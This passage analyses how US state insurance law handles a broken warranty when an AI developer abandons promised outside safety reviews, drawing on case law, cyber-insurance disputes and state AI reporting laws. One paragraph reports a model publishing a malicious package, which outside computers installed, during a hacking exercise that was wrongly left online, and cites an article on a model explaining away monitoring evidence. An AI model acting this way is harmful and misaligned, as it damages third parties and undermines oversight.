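Neither case settled whether the insurer must show a link between the breach and the loss. A California appeal court dealt with that question in *Gray v American Safety Indemnity* (2018), which concerned liability insurance, the kind an AI developer would need. Tenants in Los Angeles had sued their landlord over vermin, broken doors, poor heating and missing smoke detectors. The landlord's policy made working smoke detectors in every unit a condition precedent, and provided that breaking any warranty would make the cover "null and void".

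The tenants, who had taken over the landlord's rights against the insurer, argued that the breach had no connection with the condition insured against. According to PropertyCasualty360's *No coverage for landlord over missing smoke detectors* (2018), the court held that the insurer did not need to show a connection, and that breaking even an "immaterial warranty" voids a policy that expressly provides for it. The decision is unpublished, so lawyers generally cannot cite it as precedent in California, but it closely follows section 448 of the code. An insurer whose policy has equally strict wording could use the missing review of Model A to refuse the claim for the billing breach.

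### New York and the material-increase test

In California, the consequences of a breach depend on how important the promise was, while in New York they depend on how the breach affected the risk. The difference matters for small breaches. For example, if a developer promised to keep version 4 of its safety framework in force and then corrected typos in it, a literal reading would mean it had broken a material promise, even though the change did not make a loss more likely.

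Under Section 3106, set out in the New York State Senate's *Warranty defined; effect of breach*, a term is a warranty if it makes the start of the contract, or the insurer's liability, depend on the existence of a fact that tends to reduce the risk of a covered loss, or on the absence of a fact that tends to increase it. A term requiring an outside review fits this definition because such a review tends to reduce misuse. The definition applies whether the policy calls the term a warranty, a condition precedent or something else.

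The definition does not cover terms with no bearing on the risk, such as a duty to pay the premium, so the section does not protect a policyholder that breaks one. Section 11 of the UK Act has the same gap.

In New York, a breach of warranty cannot end the contract or defeat a claim unless it "materially increases the risk of loss, damage or injury" that the policy covers. The insurer has to prove this. The trial judge in *Triple Diamond Cafe v Those Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's London* explained that a warranty defence fails without such proof, citing a 2006 appeal ruling, *Anjay Corp v Those Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's of London*.

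Triple Diamond Cafe had warranted that its burglar alarm would be "fully operational" throughout the policy. When the cafe claimed for a fire, the insurer refused to pay because nobody had switched the alarm on. A New York appeal court upheld the dismissal of the claim. It agreed that the clause was a warranty because it was a promise about something "the insurer considers significant to its risk of liability" (New York Appellate Digest, 2015).

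Barclay Damon's *Appellate Division Dismisses Fire Claim Where Insured Failed to Comply with Policy* notes that the trial judge read "fully operational" to require the café to activate the alarm. By the same reasoning, a developer that hired a reviewer but never gave it access to the model would have broken its promise. The result also suggests that failing to take a precaution against burglary can defeat a fire claim in New York, presumably because intruders can start fires.

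Another New York appeal ruling, in the legal database FindLaw, has clearer facts. A property owner had warranted to keep its building locked and secured, but left it open, and squatters moved in. After a fire, the insurer relied on sworn statements and reports from the city's fire department and fire marshal. The court held that this evidence established both the breach and a material increase in the risk.

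The New York test concerns the risk while the policy was in force, so the insurer does not have to show that the breach caused the loss. If squatters move into an unlocked building and a fire then starts in faulty wiring, the insurer may still win. Under section 11 of the UK Act, the owner could try to show that the unlocked door could not have made that fire more likely.

But the test also protects policyholders from some technical defences. In *MOK*, the London judge let the insurers rely on a missing pipeline certificate, even though someone had inspected the pipes. A New York insurer would have to prove that the lack of a certificate materially increased the risk, which would be hard after a proper inspection. (As a marine cargo policy, MOK's might fall outside section 3106, but a certificate for an AI model would not.)

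The timing of the loss also matters. If a reviewed model had caused a loss on 20 April, before Model A's release, the developer in the worked example could argue that adopting version 5 had not yet increased any risk. In the UK, cover would already be suspended, and the developer would have to rely on section 11 to recover.

The insurer could point to the definition of risk, which includes "both physical and moral hazards", where moral hazard covers the policyholder's own honesty and care. It might argue that a developer that has started to drop safeguards has become a worse risk in general. This argument would be more convincing if the developer had hidden the change than if it had published the new version with reasons.

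### Distinct kinds of loss in New York

Section 3106(b) also provides that, if a policy specifies two or more distinct kinds of loss, a breach defeats recovery only for the kinds to which the warranty relates and whose risk the breach materially increased. Under such a policy, an insurer could not refuse a theft claim because a smoke detector was missing.

Whether a developer can use this rule depends on how the policy describes its cover. A policy that promises to pay "all sums for which the insured becomes legally liable" specifies only one kind of loss, so an increase in the risk of misuse might defeat every claim. If the policy has one part for harm caused by models and another for failures of the company's own business systems, the billing breach falls under the second part. The missing review is unrelated to that part, so the developer keeps its cover.

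Not every list would help, because the section's kinds of "loss, damage or injury" could mean kinds of harm rather than kinds of cause. Suppose the policy lists bodily injury, property damage and loss of personal data. The billing breach involves personal data, but so might an attack on a hospital's records using Model A. The insurer could argue that the missing review increased the risk of that whole category. A developer would therefore want the policy to list harm from its models separately from harm through its other systems.

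Section 3106 also does not apply to marine insurance warranties about navigation, transit or transportation, or to terms about what the policyholder does after a loss, such as giving notice or supplying proof. If the developer must send the reviewer's report within thirty days of a claim, for example, the section does not excuse a late report. Parts of FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Insurance Law*, updated in January 2026, confirm that both exceptions and the rule on distinct kinds of loss remain in place.

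A false statement in the application is a separate matter. Sellers reports in *Associated Industries voids liability policy over engineer's false application* that a New York appeals court let an insurer rescind an entire policy because of such a statement.

### Nebraska, Wisconsin and Texas

Nebraska's rule is among the most favourable to policyholders. According to FindLaw's *Nebraska Revised Statutes Chapter 44. Insurance § 44-358*, a breach of a warranty or condition does not free the insurer unless the breach "shall exist at the time of the loss and contribute to the loss". This applies to any insurance contract, whatever the policy provides.

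*Devese v. Transguard Ins. Co* (2011), a Nebraska Supreme Court case, shows how much a causation requirement can change the result. Stephen O'Bryant, a truck driver, had accident cover that excluded any loss while he was driving without a valid commercial licence. He lost his licence in April 2004 because of an unpaid court judgment from a car accident, and died in a collision at the end of June. The court agreed that the policy did not require any link between the missing licence and the collision. But the statute did, and the insurer had offered no evidence about the cause of the collision or O'Bryant's ability as a driver, so the court sent the case back to the trial court.

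The insurer also argued that the link was obvious because O'Bryant should not have been driving at all. The judges answered that the breach was his failure to keep a valid licence, not his driving. The insurer in the worked example would probably argue similarly that, if the developer had kept its promise, Model A would not have been on the market without a review. Under the reasoning in *Devese*, the insurer would also have to show that the missing review itself contributed to the harm, for instance because a competent reviewer would have found the fault.

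A Nebraska insurer has a heavier burden than a UK insurer, which can refuse the claim unless the developer shows that the breach could not have increased the risk. If nobody can tell what a review of Model A would have found, a UK insurer can refuse a claim that a Nebraska insurer would have to pay.

Like New York, Nebraska treats duties after a loss separately. The Nebraska Court of Appeals (1994) quoted an earlier ruling that the statute concerns whether a loss is recoverable, not how the money is collected. If it also covered procedure, an insurer could never insist on notice of a claim, because late notice cannot contribute to a loss that has already happened.

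Wisconsin combines the two approaches. Under section 631.11(3), as reproduced by FindLaw, a breach affects the insurer's obligations only if it exists when the loss occurs and either increases the risk at that time or contributes to the loss. Increased risk is easier for an insurer to prove than contribution, but it is somewhat unclear which risk counts. In June, the missing review increased the risk of misuse but not of a billing breach, and the insurer could argue that any increase is enough. The developer would reply that the rule must mean the risk of the loss that actually happened, because otherwise an irrelevant breach could defeat almost any claim.

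Another part of the Wisconsin section prevents an insurer from relying on a failed condition that it knew about when it issued the policy. This might help a developer that had openly dropped its reviews before the policy began, but it would not help one that dropped them three months into the policy.

Texas also has a contribution rule, but it is narrow. Section 862.054 of FindLaw's *Texas Insurance Code* covers fire insurance on personal property, meaning movable things rather than land or buildings. In an old case, Midpage's *McKinney v. Schlatter*, the policy required the owner of a cotton gin to install three fire extinguishers and whitewash the walls. The owner did neither, but the court held under an earlier version of the statute that these failures did not void the policy.

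A developer could use the Texas rule if a fire destroyed its servers, but not for the claims in the worked example, which are all for liability to other people. Ordinary Texas contract law would decide those claims, and it gives much more weight to the policy's terms.

### When an exclusion is really a condition

An insurer might try to avoid these statutes by rewriting its warranty as an exclusion or a limit on coverage. This can work because insurers are free to choose which risks they accept. A fire policy, for example, does not cover floods, and courts do not ask whether the flood exclusion contributed to the loss.

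Nebraska's courts used to accept such relabelling. In *Omaha Sky Divers* (1973), an aircraft policy excluded flights by pilots without a valid medical certificate. The plane crashed because of a brake failure, which had nothing to do with the pilot's health, but the court treated the clause as an exclusion and the insurer did not have to pay.

The Nebraska Supreme Court overruled that part of the decision in *D & S Realty v Markel* (2010), which concerned water damage to a building left empty for more than 60 days. The court repeated in *Devese* that a clause is a condition, whatever its label, if it requires the policyholder "to avoid an increased hazard". The judges drew on an article by Works (1982) about which terms the Nebraska statute covers. They saw no meaningful difference between excluding cover unless a condition is met and granting cover if it is met.

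An insurer in Nebraska can still limit its cover to flights by medically fit pilots, because that limit defines the risk it is insuring. But it cannot require a certificate as proof of fitness and then refuse a claim when the missing certificate made no difference to the loss.

The same distinction applies to AI. A policy could exclude "loss caused by a model's help in making a biological weapon", because this removes a real danger from the cover. An exclusion of "loss arising from any model that no outside reviewer tested" is more like the clause about the pilot's certificate. A review is evidence that a model is safe enough to release, but a model may be safe without one. A Nebraska court would probably treat the clause as a condition and ask whether the lack of a review contributed to the harm.

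Texas reached the opposite result for an empty building. Cozen O'Connor's *Texas Supreme Court Clarifies Scope and Application of the “Anti-Technicality” Statute* describes *Greene v Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2014), in which a house burned down after a fire spread from a neighbouring property. The policy did not cover fire if the house had been vacant. Both sides agreed that the vacancy had not contributed to the loss, but the Texas Supreme Court still ruled for the insurer. The anti-technicality statute applies only to a "breach or violation", and leaving the house empty was neither because the owner had not promised to live there.

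Under the Texas approach, an insurer could avoid a contribution rule by excluding models released without outside review instead of asking the developer to promise a review. The Nebraska view seems to fit the purpose of a contribution rule better, because the two wordings put the policyholder in the same position. But it makes it harder for an insurer to sell cheaper cover for reviewed models only.

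New York's definition covers any provision with the "effect" of a condition precedent, so relabelling a clause as an exclusion should be difficult there as well. If a court did accept the relabelling, the insurer would have to prove that the exclusion is clear, that it applies, and that no other reasonable reading exists, according to ALFA International's *Regulatory Limits on Claims Handling* (2024). New York courts normally resolve an ambiguity against the insurer if outside evidence does not settle it. They make an exception when sophisticated parties negotiated the policy, which would often be the case for a frontier developer and its insurers.

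California insurers have less need to relabel terms, since the code does not require a link between the breach and the loss, but they sometimes mix the forms anyway. One builder's liability policy had a "contractors warranty endorsement" that removed cover for a subcontractor's work unless the builder had obtained an indemnity agreement and a certificate of insurance. FindLaw's *N. Am. Capacity Ins. Co. v. Claremont Liab. Ins. Co., No. B207878* (2009) reports that the appeal court enforced it as a precondition of cover. An AI insurer could use similar wording to make a developer obtain safety undertakings from the companies that train or host its models.

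A third method is to keep the policy from starting until a condition is met. In *Fox v Catholic Knights*, a Wisconsin life insurance case, the applicant died before taking a required blood test. FindLaw's copy of the judgment shows that the state's Supreme Court sided with the insurer, which had argued that no policy was in effect and that the statute did not cover such a condition. If an AI insurer started cover only after receiving a reviewer's report on every existing model, a developer in Wisconsin might have no protection until then. New York's section expressly includes conditions on "the taking effect" of the contract, so this method should not work there.

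### Surplus-lines insurers

A surplus-lines insurer has no licence in the state but may cover risks that licensed insurers will not take. Liability for a frontier AI model is the sort of risk that surplus-lines insurers often cover. States usually give them more freedom to set prices and policy wording, so a developer cannot assume that every protection in the state's insurance code applies.

New York's section 3106 makes no exception for surplus-lines insurers. Judges applied it without apparent difficulty in *Anjay* and *Triple Diamond*, which both involved underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, who normally sell in New York as surplus-lines insurers. Nebraska's rule covers "any contract or policy of insurance", which is broad enough to include surplus lines. California's warranty sections do not distinguish between kinds of insurer.

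The position in Wisconsin is less certain because rules published by the Wisconsin State Legislature let the insurance commissioner exempt classes of contract or insurer from the chapter that contains section 631.11. A developer would have to check whether an exemption applied before relying on that section. The question hardly matters in Texas, since the Texas statute does not cover liability policies from any insurer.

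Florida has an increase-of-risk rule for certain marine policies, but the rule is in a chapter of the state's insurance code that the legislature made largely inapplicable to surplus-lines insurers in 2009. A boat owner could therefore have the rule's protection with a licensed insurer and lose it by buying nearly identical cover in the surplus-lines market.

### Which state's law applies

A frontier developer may have its headquarters in California, an insurer in London and victims in every state. If the policy does not specify a governing law, courts commonly apply the law of the state with the closest connection to the contract. For a company with risks across the country, New York courts have used its principal place of business as a proxy for the location of the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California's comparatively strict rules would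 probably apply to either company.

The victims' location would probably not change which law governs the policy. If someone misused Model A to harm a hospital in Omaha, the developer's liability to the hospital might depend on Nebraska law. But whether the insurer had to pay would depend on the law governing the policy, and Nebraska has little connection with a contract between a Californian company and a London insurer.

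Large commercial policies often name a governing law. A New York statute lets the parties to most contracts worth at least $250,000 choose New York law even if they have no connection with the state. A developer in San Francisco could therefore agree to be governed by New York's section 3106 instead of California's rules. A London insurer might prefer English law, in which case the 2015 Act would apply.

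Courts elsewhere do not always accept such a choice. Many states follow a principle from the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary of American case law, that lets a court reject the chosen law if it conflicts with a fundamental policy of another state that has a materially greater interest in the dispute and whose law would otherwise have applied. A Nebraska company might invoke this principle against an insurance policy with a California choice-of-law clause, since Nebraska's contribution rule applies whatever the contract provides. A Californian developer would find this argument harder to make, because California's code allows strict warranties.

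One of the two best-known US Supreme Court decisions on the subject, *Wilburn Boat v Fireman's Fund* (1955), concerned a houseboat destroyed by fire on Lake Texoma, between Texas and Oklahoma. The insurer refused to pay because the owners had broken promises not to transfer or pledge the boat and to use it only for private pleasure. The lower courts enforced these promises strictly under federal maritime law. The Supreme Court found no established federal rule and declined to create one, so state law applied. That mattered to the owners because Texas already had a predecessor of section 862.054, which allowed an insurer to refuse payment only if the breach contributed to the loss.

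*Great Lakes Insurance v Raiders Retreat Realty* (2024) concerned a yacht that ran aground in Florida. The insurer refused the claim because the owner had not kept the yacht's fire-extinguishing equipment properly inspected, although there had been no fire. Under the policy, New York law applied where federal maritime law had no settled rule, but the owner, a Pennsylvania company, wanted to rely on Pennsylvania law. The Supreme Court unanimously held that choice-of-law clauses in maritime contracts are presumptively enforceable, with narrow exceptions, and that a conflict with Pennsylvania's public policy was not one of them.

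Together the decisions let a marine insurer choose a favourable state's law and usually have that choice enforced. New York is a natural choice, because the marine exception in section 3106 removes the material-increase test for many promises about ships. But neither decision governs an AI liability policy. The presumption in *Great Lakes* is a rule of federal maritime law, which exists partly to give shipping a uniform system. A court hearing an AI policy dispute would apply its own state's choice-of-law rules, and could give more weight to another state's protections for policyholders.

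### The worked example under US rules

Suppose New York law governs the example, and the insurer proves that dropping the outside review materially increased the risk of harm from the developer's models, but not the risk of a billing breach. Section 3106 limits when an insurer can rely on a breach of warranty, but it does not specify what happens to later losses once the developer has remedied that breach, so the result also depends on the policy. The policy might end cover permanently on breach. It might instead suspend cover until the developer remedies the breach and, like the UK Act, exclude later losses that result from events during the suspension.

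The table gives the result for both, with and without a policy that distinguishes kinds of loss. "Kinds named" means that the policy distinguishes harm caused by models from failures of business systems. The California row assumes that the court treats the outside review as a material promise and applies section 449. In the Nebraska rows, the missing review contributed to losses 3 and 4 unless otherwise stated.

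| Rule | Losses paid | Total |
|---|---|---|
| California, cover ends from the breach | 1 | $20m |
| New York, no kinds named, cover ends permanently | 1 | $20m |
| New York, kinds named, cover ends permanently | 1, 2 | $70m |
| New York, no kinds named, cover suspended | 1, 5 | $30m |
| New York, kinds named, cover suspended | 1, 2, 5 | $80m |
| Nebraska, loss 4 dated to October | 1, 2, 4, 5 | $120m |
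| Nebraska, loss 4 dated to June | 1, 2, 5 | $80m |
| Nebraska, loss 4 dated to October, review would not have helped with loss 3 | All | $200m |

In New York, the developer recovers $50m more if the policy names distinct kinds of loss, because its breach of the policy terms then does not defeat the billing claim. This is true however the policy treats that breach. In Nebraska, the developer recovers the $50m without such wording, because the missing model review did not contribute to the billing breach.

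The date of loss 4 matters in Nebraska because an insurer can rely on a breach only if it still exists when the loss happens. An occurrence policy covers harm according to when it happens, which favours dating the loss to October, after the developer had remedied the breach. The insurer would argue that the loss began with the intrusion. That argument is weaker in Nebraska than in London because the Nebraska statute has no equivalent of the UK Act's words about a loss "attributable to something happening" during the breach. If the argument succeeded, the insurer would save $40m.

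For loss 3, the insurer owes the further $80m unless it can show that the missing review would have helped to prevent the misuse of Model A. If it cannot show this and loss 4 dates from October, the total is $200m. If loss 4 instead dates from June, the total is $160m, or $200m if the insurer also fails to connect the missing review with the June intrusion.

The developer could recover less in Wisconsin than in Nebraska. The breach existed on 10 June and increased the risk of misuse at that time. If any increase in risk is enough for the insurer to refuse a claim, it can refuse the billing claim as well as loss 3, and the developer's total recovery falls to $70m with loss 4 dated to October. If the breach must have increased the risk of the kind of loss that occurred, the developer recovers $120m, as in Nebraska.

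## Do insurers enforce promised safeguards, and what must they prove?

The results so far assume that the insurer can prove the breach and chooses to rely on it. No dispute between an AI developer and its insurer over a broken safety promise appears to be public, so the closest evidence comes from cyber insurance. For more than a decade, cyber insurers have made cover depend on technical safeguards such as prompt software updates and multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

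### Cottage Health's security controls

For about eight weeks in late 2013, anyone on the internet could access the medical records of some 32,500 patients of Cottage Health, a hospital network in Southern California. The parties settled the resulting class action for $4.125m. Cottage's insurer, Columbia Casualty, paid the settlement, over $168,000 in defence costs and over $860,000 for the response to the breach. It then sued Cottage to recover the full amount, about $5.15m (Columbia Casualty, *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments*, 2016).

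When it applied for cover, Cottage had answered yes to a list of security questions, including whether it installed patches within 30 days and replaced factory default settings. The policy treated those answers as representations, and a material misstatement made it void. Cottage also warranted, "as a condition precedent to coverage", that it would maintain every control it had named. An exclusion removed cover for any loss "in any way involving" a failure to "continuously implement" those controls.

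Columbia alleged that Cottage's server had allowed anonymous access ever since its operating system was installed, and that some software was so old that no patches existed for it. If so, Cottage's answers were false from the start, which is why Columbia could ask the court to rescind the whole policy. If a developer drops its outside reviews only after the policy begins, the insurer would have to rely on the warranty or the exclusion.

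The exclusion had exceptions that an AI developer might want to copy. It did not apply if Cottage replaced a control with one "at least as effective", or if an employee bypassed a control negligently or without authority. With similar wording, a developer would keep its cover if it switched to a better outside reviewer or if an engineer secretly released an untested model, but would lose it if the board decided to stop the reviews. The parties might argue at length about whether a new test was as effective as the old one.

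No court is known to have decided whether the exclusion barred coverage. Columbia first sued in May 2015, but the judge dismissed the case in July because the policy required mediation or arbitration first (Larose and Adams, 2015, *Federal Court Dismisses (Without Prejudice) CNA’s Cyber Insurance Lawsuit*). The ruling did not address the exclusion (Business Insurance, 2015). Mediation failed, and Columbia sued again in May 2016. The court then paused that suit because of a parallel case in state court (Sistrunk, 2017, *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told*). In September 2017, nearly four years after the breach, Columbia was still arguing about the pause on appeal (Mealey's, 2017).

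The law firm Reed Smith (2023) notes that some exclusions of this kind list specific practices, while others refer only to "industry standards". It argues that the broadest versions give an insurer grounds to refuse almost any data-breach claim. An exclusion for "any failure to follow the safety framework" would pose the same risk to an AI developer. A framework contains dozens of commitments, and after an accident a thorough investigator will probably find one that somebody missed.

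### Hamilton's missing authentication

Hamilton, Ontario, lost its insurance claim without going to court. In February 2024 attackers disabled about 80% of the city's network and demanded roughly C$18.5m, which the city did not pay. By July 2025 it had spent C$18.3m on response and recovery. Hamilton had not finished introducing multi-factor authentication (MFA). Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025) reports that the city's policy did not cover losses where the absence of MFA was the root cause of the breach.

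The insurer had asked for MFA in late 2022, according to a member of the city's staff, and a councillor said the city knew in 2023 that it did not comply. The city had a third party review the refusal, which found it was in line with the policy, according to CP24 (2025), and Hamilton did not sue. CHCH puts the refused claim at C$5m, so even if the insurer had paid in full, the city would still have paid about C$13.3m itself.

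Hamilton's policy let the insurer refuse only losses that the missing safeguard had caused, which made the term a version of a contribution rule. An investigator can often trace how an attacker got in and check whether that route required a second proof of identity. It is much harder to say what an outside reviewer would have found in a model that nobody reviewed. With a root-cause term like Hamilton's, an AI insurer probably could not refuse the $50m billing claim in the worked example, and it might struggle to refuse the $80m claim for misuse of Model A.

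Travelers, a US insurer, obtained the harsher remedy of rescission against International Control Services, an Illinois electronics company. Travelers alleged that the company had misrepresented its use of multi-factor authentication. In August 2022 the two sides agreed that the policy was void from the start and covered no claims, Insurance Journal (2022) reported, so the court did not have to decide whether the company had misrepresented anything.

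### How often insurers refuse

There seems to be no good figure for how often insurers refuse cyber claims because of a missing safeguard. US insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without payment in 2024 and 9,941 with payment, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. About 74% of closed claims were therefore unpaid, but this is not a refusal rate, because many of the unpaid claims were on excess policies, which pay only once another policy has run out. Among primary policies the unpaid share was 65%, and a claim can also close without payment because the loss was smaller than the deductible.

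The broker Willis, however, analysed 5,500 cyber claims from 2013 to 2026 and found that insurance adequately covered more than 95% of average data-breach losses, according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). Willis makes money by arranging insurance, and its figure measures how much of the loss was covered rather than how many policyholders got nothing. Gavin Mead of the accountancy firm PwC told Cybersecurity Dive that policyholders are now recovering a smaller share of their costs. He said disputes often centre on whether policyholders were actually enforcing MFA and other security practices during the breach.

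Insurers do invoke these terms, and can succeed without a judgment. But this is limited evidence about frontier developers. A city has little reason to fight over C$5m when its own reviewer agrees with the insurer, while a developer with an $80m claim and a team of lawyers would have much more. A developer's safeguards may also be harder to verify. An insurer can usually check records to see whether a login required a second proof of identity, but two experts could disagree about whether a week of testing by an outside firm amounted to a review.

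### The version, the departure and the dates

To prove a breach, an AI insurer would have to show which version of the framework the developer promised to follow, how the developer departed from it, and when. English law puts this burden on the insurer, and the developer's own burden under section 11 arises only after the insurer has proved the breach.

It should be easy to prove which version of the safety practices the insured promised to follow if the insurer attached a copy to the policy, but it can be harder to prove what the terms mean. *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind* (Hinton, 2026) describes a manufacturer that required multi-factor authentication (MFA) on every account but still lost £150,000, because it allowed codes sent by text message and an attacker captured them. Hinton quotes the broker Marsh as saying that between 90% and 100% of applicants now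 say they have MFA, so the answer no longer helps insurers tell good risks from bad ones. Insurers will have the same problem if every AI developer comes to promise "outside review". The policy would need to state who may do the review, what access the reviewer gets and what the tests must cover.

How the insurer proves a departure depends on whether the developer publicly changed its framework or privately failed to follow it. A public revision leaves a dated document. Anthropic's changelog, for example, would let an insurer compare the old and new texts and show the date the new one took effect. But a new text does not prove a change in conduct, because a developer could drop the requirement for outside review from its framework and still use its outside reviewer.

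A developer can stop following its published safeguards without changing the published text. The evidence is then in its own test logs, contracts with reviewers, release approvals and staff messages. An insurer that wants to see these records before a lawsuit needs a clause giving it access. It could also require a signed certificate for each release stating who tested the model and on which dates. That would make a lapse harder to hide, since someone at the company would have to sign a false statement.

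An insurer may have to prove when a breach began, as well as that it happened. Suppose a developer promised to keep a misuse filter running, and its logs show that the filter was off on 30 June but don't cover any earlier date. Loss 3 happened on 20 June. Unless the insurer can show that the filter was already off by then, it has not proved a breach at the time of the loss and would owe the $80m. An insurer should therefore require the developer to keep continuous logs and preserve them after an incident.

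### Records that state laws require

Three state laws will produce some of this evidence even if the insurer has not asked for it. One is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

| Law | In effect from | Records that could help an insurer |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The framework; material changes, with reasons, within 30 days; a report on each new model; incident reports to the state, normally within 15 days |
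| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The framework; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | The framework and incident reports; annual independent audits from 2028 |

The California report on each new model may be the most useful of these, because a large developer must describe in it how far outside evaluators were involved. If SB 53 applied to the developer in the worked example, its report on Model A, due around the 1 May release, should disclose that no outsider had tested the model. The insurer would then have a dated admission without needing the developer's internal files.

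The other records are harder to get or less direct. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so an insurer would have to get them from the developer, by contract or in litigation. A developer may also redact sensitive material from what it publishes, though it must keep the full text for five years. Illinois's audits could give an insurer an independent assessment of whether a developer followed its framework, but the first ones are more than a year away.

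These laws concern whether the developer followed its current framework, while the insurer wants to know whether it followed the version in the policy. The developer in the example could therefore have complied with California law when it adopted version 5 and still have broken its warranty. Conversely, missing a reporting deadline may violate the statute without breaching any promise to the insurer.

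Developers also publish accounts of their own failures. In September 2026 Anthropic described how its model Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package in a public software repository during a hacking exercise. Fifteen outside computers installed it. The exercise was supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's evaluations had left it connected. Hinton (2026), in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*, discussed the account alongside the writer Erin Kenneally's question from a year earlier about whether a liability policy would cover customers' lawsuits over unauthorised access by a company's AI agents.

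Whether an account like this helps prove a breach depends on what the developer promised. It would be strong evidence against a developer that had warranted to run all hacking tests on isolated networks. A developer that had promised only to take reasonable steps might blame the partner. The account would be irrelevant to a promise of outside review before release. A company that expects its insurer to use its report against it also has a reason to write a shorter one.

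### When the insurer reads the announcement and keeps the premium

A public revision is the easiest breach to prove, but it also creates the greatest risk of waiver, because the insurer may have known about it all along. In a variation on the worked example, the developer announces version 5 in a post on 1 April and never restores the outside reviews. The underwriter reads the post that week and does nothing. The insurer accepts a premium instalment in July and renews the policy for another year in December. It cites the 1 April change only after that, when it refuses to pay for loss 3.

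In English law, an insurer can waive a breach by election or estoppel. Election applies when a party must choose between two inconsistent rights, such as ending a contract and keeping it alive. The insurer must know the facts and, since *Peyman v Lanjani* (1985), must also know that it has the right to choose. It must then communicate its choice clearly. Estoppel applies when the insurer has clearly indicated that it will not rely on the breach and the developer has acted on this, so that it would be unfair for the insurer to change its mind.

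The developer would have some trouble with either. The underwriter knew of the new text but may not have known that Model A was released untested a month later. Silence also rarely communicates a choice clearly. In *Argo Systems v Liberty Insurance* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that insurers could still rely on a broken warranty even though they had refused the claim for other reasons and did not raise the warranty until years later.

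Keeping the premium is also weak evidence under the 2015 Act that the insurer has excused a breach. An insurer that takes the premium when it has grounds to avoid a policy treats the policy as still in force, which is inconsistent with avoiding it. A breach of warranty only suspends cover, however, so the insurer is entitled to the July instalment whether or not it means to excuse the breach. Because the suspension is automatic, a court might also doubt that the insurer had any choice to make, in which case the developer could rely only on estoppel.

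The renewal affects cover for the new year more than cover for the old one. Renewing in December does not clearly commit the insurer to paying for something that happened in June. But if the new policy repeats the promise to keep version 4 in force, when both sides know the developer has abandoned it, the developer would be in breach from the start. The developer could argue that the insurer must have agreed to excuse the breach, because it took a year's premium for cover it knew was suspended. An insurer that still wants version 4 should say so in writing before it renews.

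An underwriter who missed the post altogether would lack the actual knowledge that an election requires. Under section 5 of the 2015 Act, a court may presume that an insurer knows things that are common knowledge, or that insurers in its field would be expected to know. That rule decides what the developer must disclose before a contract, so it could excuse the developer for not mentioning version 5 at renewal, but presumed knowledge is not enough for an election.

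American courts use similar ideas but often give more weight to conduct. Waiver is the intentional surrender of a known right, and in many states an insurer's acceptance of premiums while knowing of a breach is good evidence of waiver. Estoppel requires the policyholder to have relied on the insurer's conduct to the policyholder's detriment. The developer might show that it would have bought other cover or restored the reviews if the insurer had objected in April. The California Supreme Court held in *Waller v Truck Insurance Exchange* (1995) that an insurer that refuses a claim on one ground does not automatically waive the others.

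Many American courts also refuse to use waiver or estoppel to create cover for a risk outside the policy. This gives insurers another reason to draft a safeguard as a limit on cover instead of a promise. A developer can argue that the insurer forgave a broken promise to test its models, but it is harder to argue that the insurer agreed by its silence to insure untested models that the policy left out.

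In Wisconsin, an insurer that learns after issuing a policy that it has grounds to rescind it, or a general defence to all claims, normally has 60 days to tell the policyholder that it intends to use them. An insurer that read the post on 1 April would have until 31 May. The deadline would not apply if a missing model review is a defence only to some claims, as the insurer might argue.

### Reserving rights

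An insurer that is unsure of its position can tell the policyholder in writing that it will handle the claim for now but may later deny cover. In both countries, this reservation of rights works by making clear that the insurer has not accepted liability. Columbia Casualty acknowledged Cottage's claim and reserved its rights in January 2014, less than two months after it heard of the breach. It named the minimum-practices exclusion in February and sent further letters in July and September as its investigation found more.

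After reading the April post, an AI insurer could send the first letter before anyone has made a claim. It could write that version 5 appears to breach the warranty, that cover is suspended, and that accepting the premium does not change this. The developer would then know it had to restore the reviews or find other cover. An insurer that keeps quiet in the hope of using the breach later takes a greater legal risk and loses the chance to get the safeguard restored before anyone is hurt.

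### New York's rule on late refusals

Section 3420(d)(2) of New York's Insurance Law requires an insurer that is refusing cover for death or bodily injury to give written notice "as soon as is reasonably possible" to the policyholder and to the injured person or other claimant. A reservation of rights does not meet this requirement. An insurer that takes too long loses the right to rely on an exclusion or a broken condition, even if the delay harmed nobody.

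The insurer's time to respond starts when it has enough information to refuse the claim. In *First Financial v Jetco* (2003), the state's highest court held that 48 days was too long for an insurer that already knew its ground for refusal and spent them looking for other insurers to share the loss. An insurer that read about version 5 in April would have little excuse for a slow answer to a claim in June. If the developer had dropped its reviews in secret, the insurer could take a reasonable time to investigate.

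The rule covers only accidents in New York under policies issued or delivered there, which the courts have read to include policies covering policyholders and risks in the state. It does not apply to property damage or financial loss, so it could not help with the billing breach if nobody was physically hurt. In *KeySpan v Munich Reinsurance* (2014), a dispute over pollution at old gas plants, the same court refused to extend the rule to other kinds of claim and left the parties to rely on ordinary waiver and estoppel.

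Misuse of Model A that injured people in New York might fall under this rule. The attacker would have acted deliberately, but in *Agoado Realty v United International* (2000) the court treated a killing by unknown intruders as an accident from the insured landlord's point of view. The insurer might still avoid the rule through the wording of its policy. It must refuse promptly if it relies on an exclusion for untested models, but not if the claim falls outside the basic grant of cover, for instance because the policy insures only "models that an outside reviewer has tested".

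### Who pays the lawyers in the meantime

Victims can sue the developer before it and the insurer have settled their dispute. Under many American liability policies, the insurer must defend any claim that the policy might cover, a duty wider than its duty to pay. While the breach is in doubt, the insurer usually has to fund the defence and reserve its rights, as Columbia did for Cottage.

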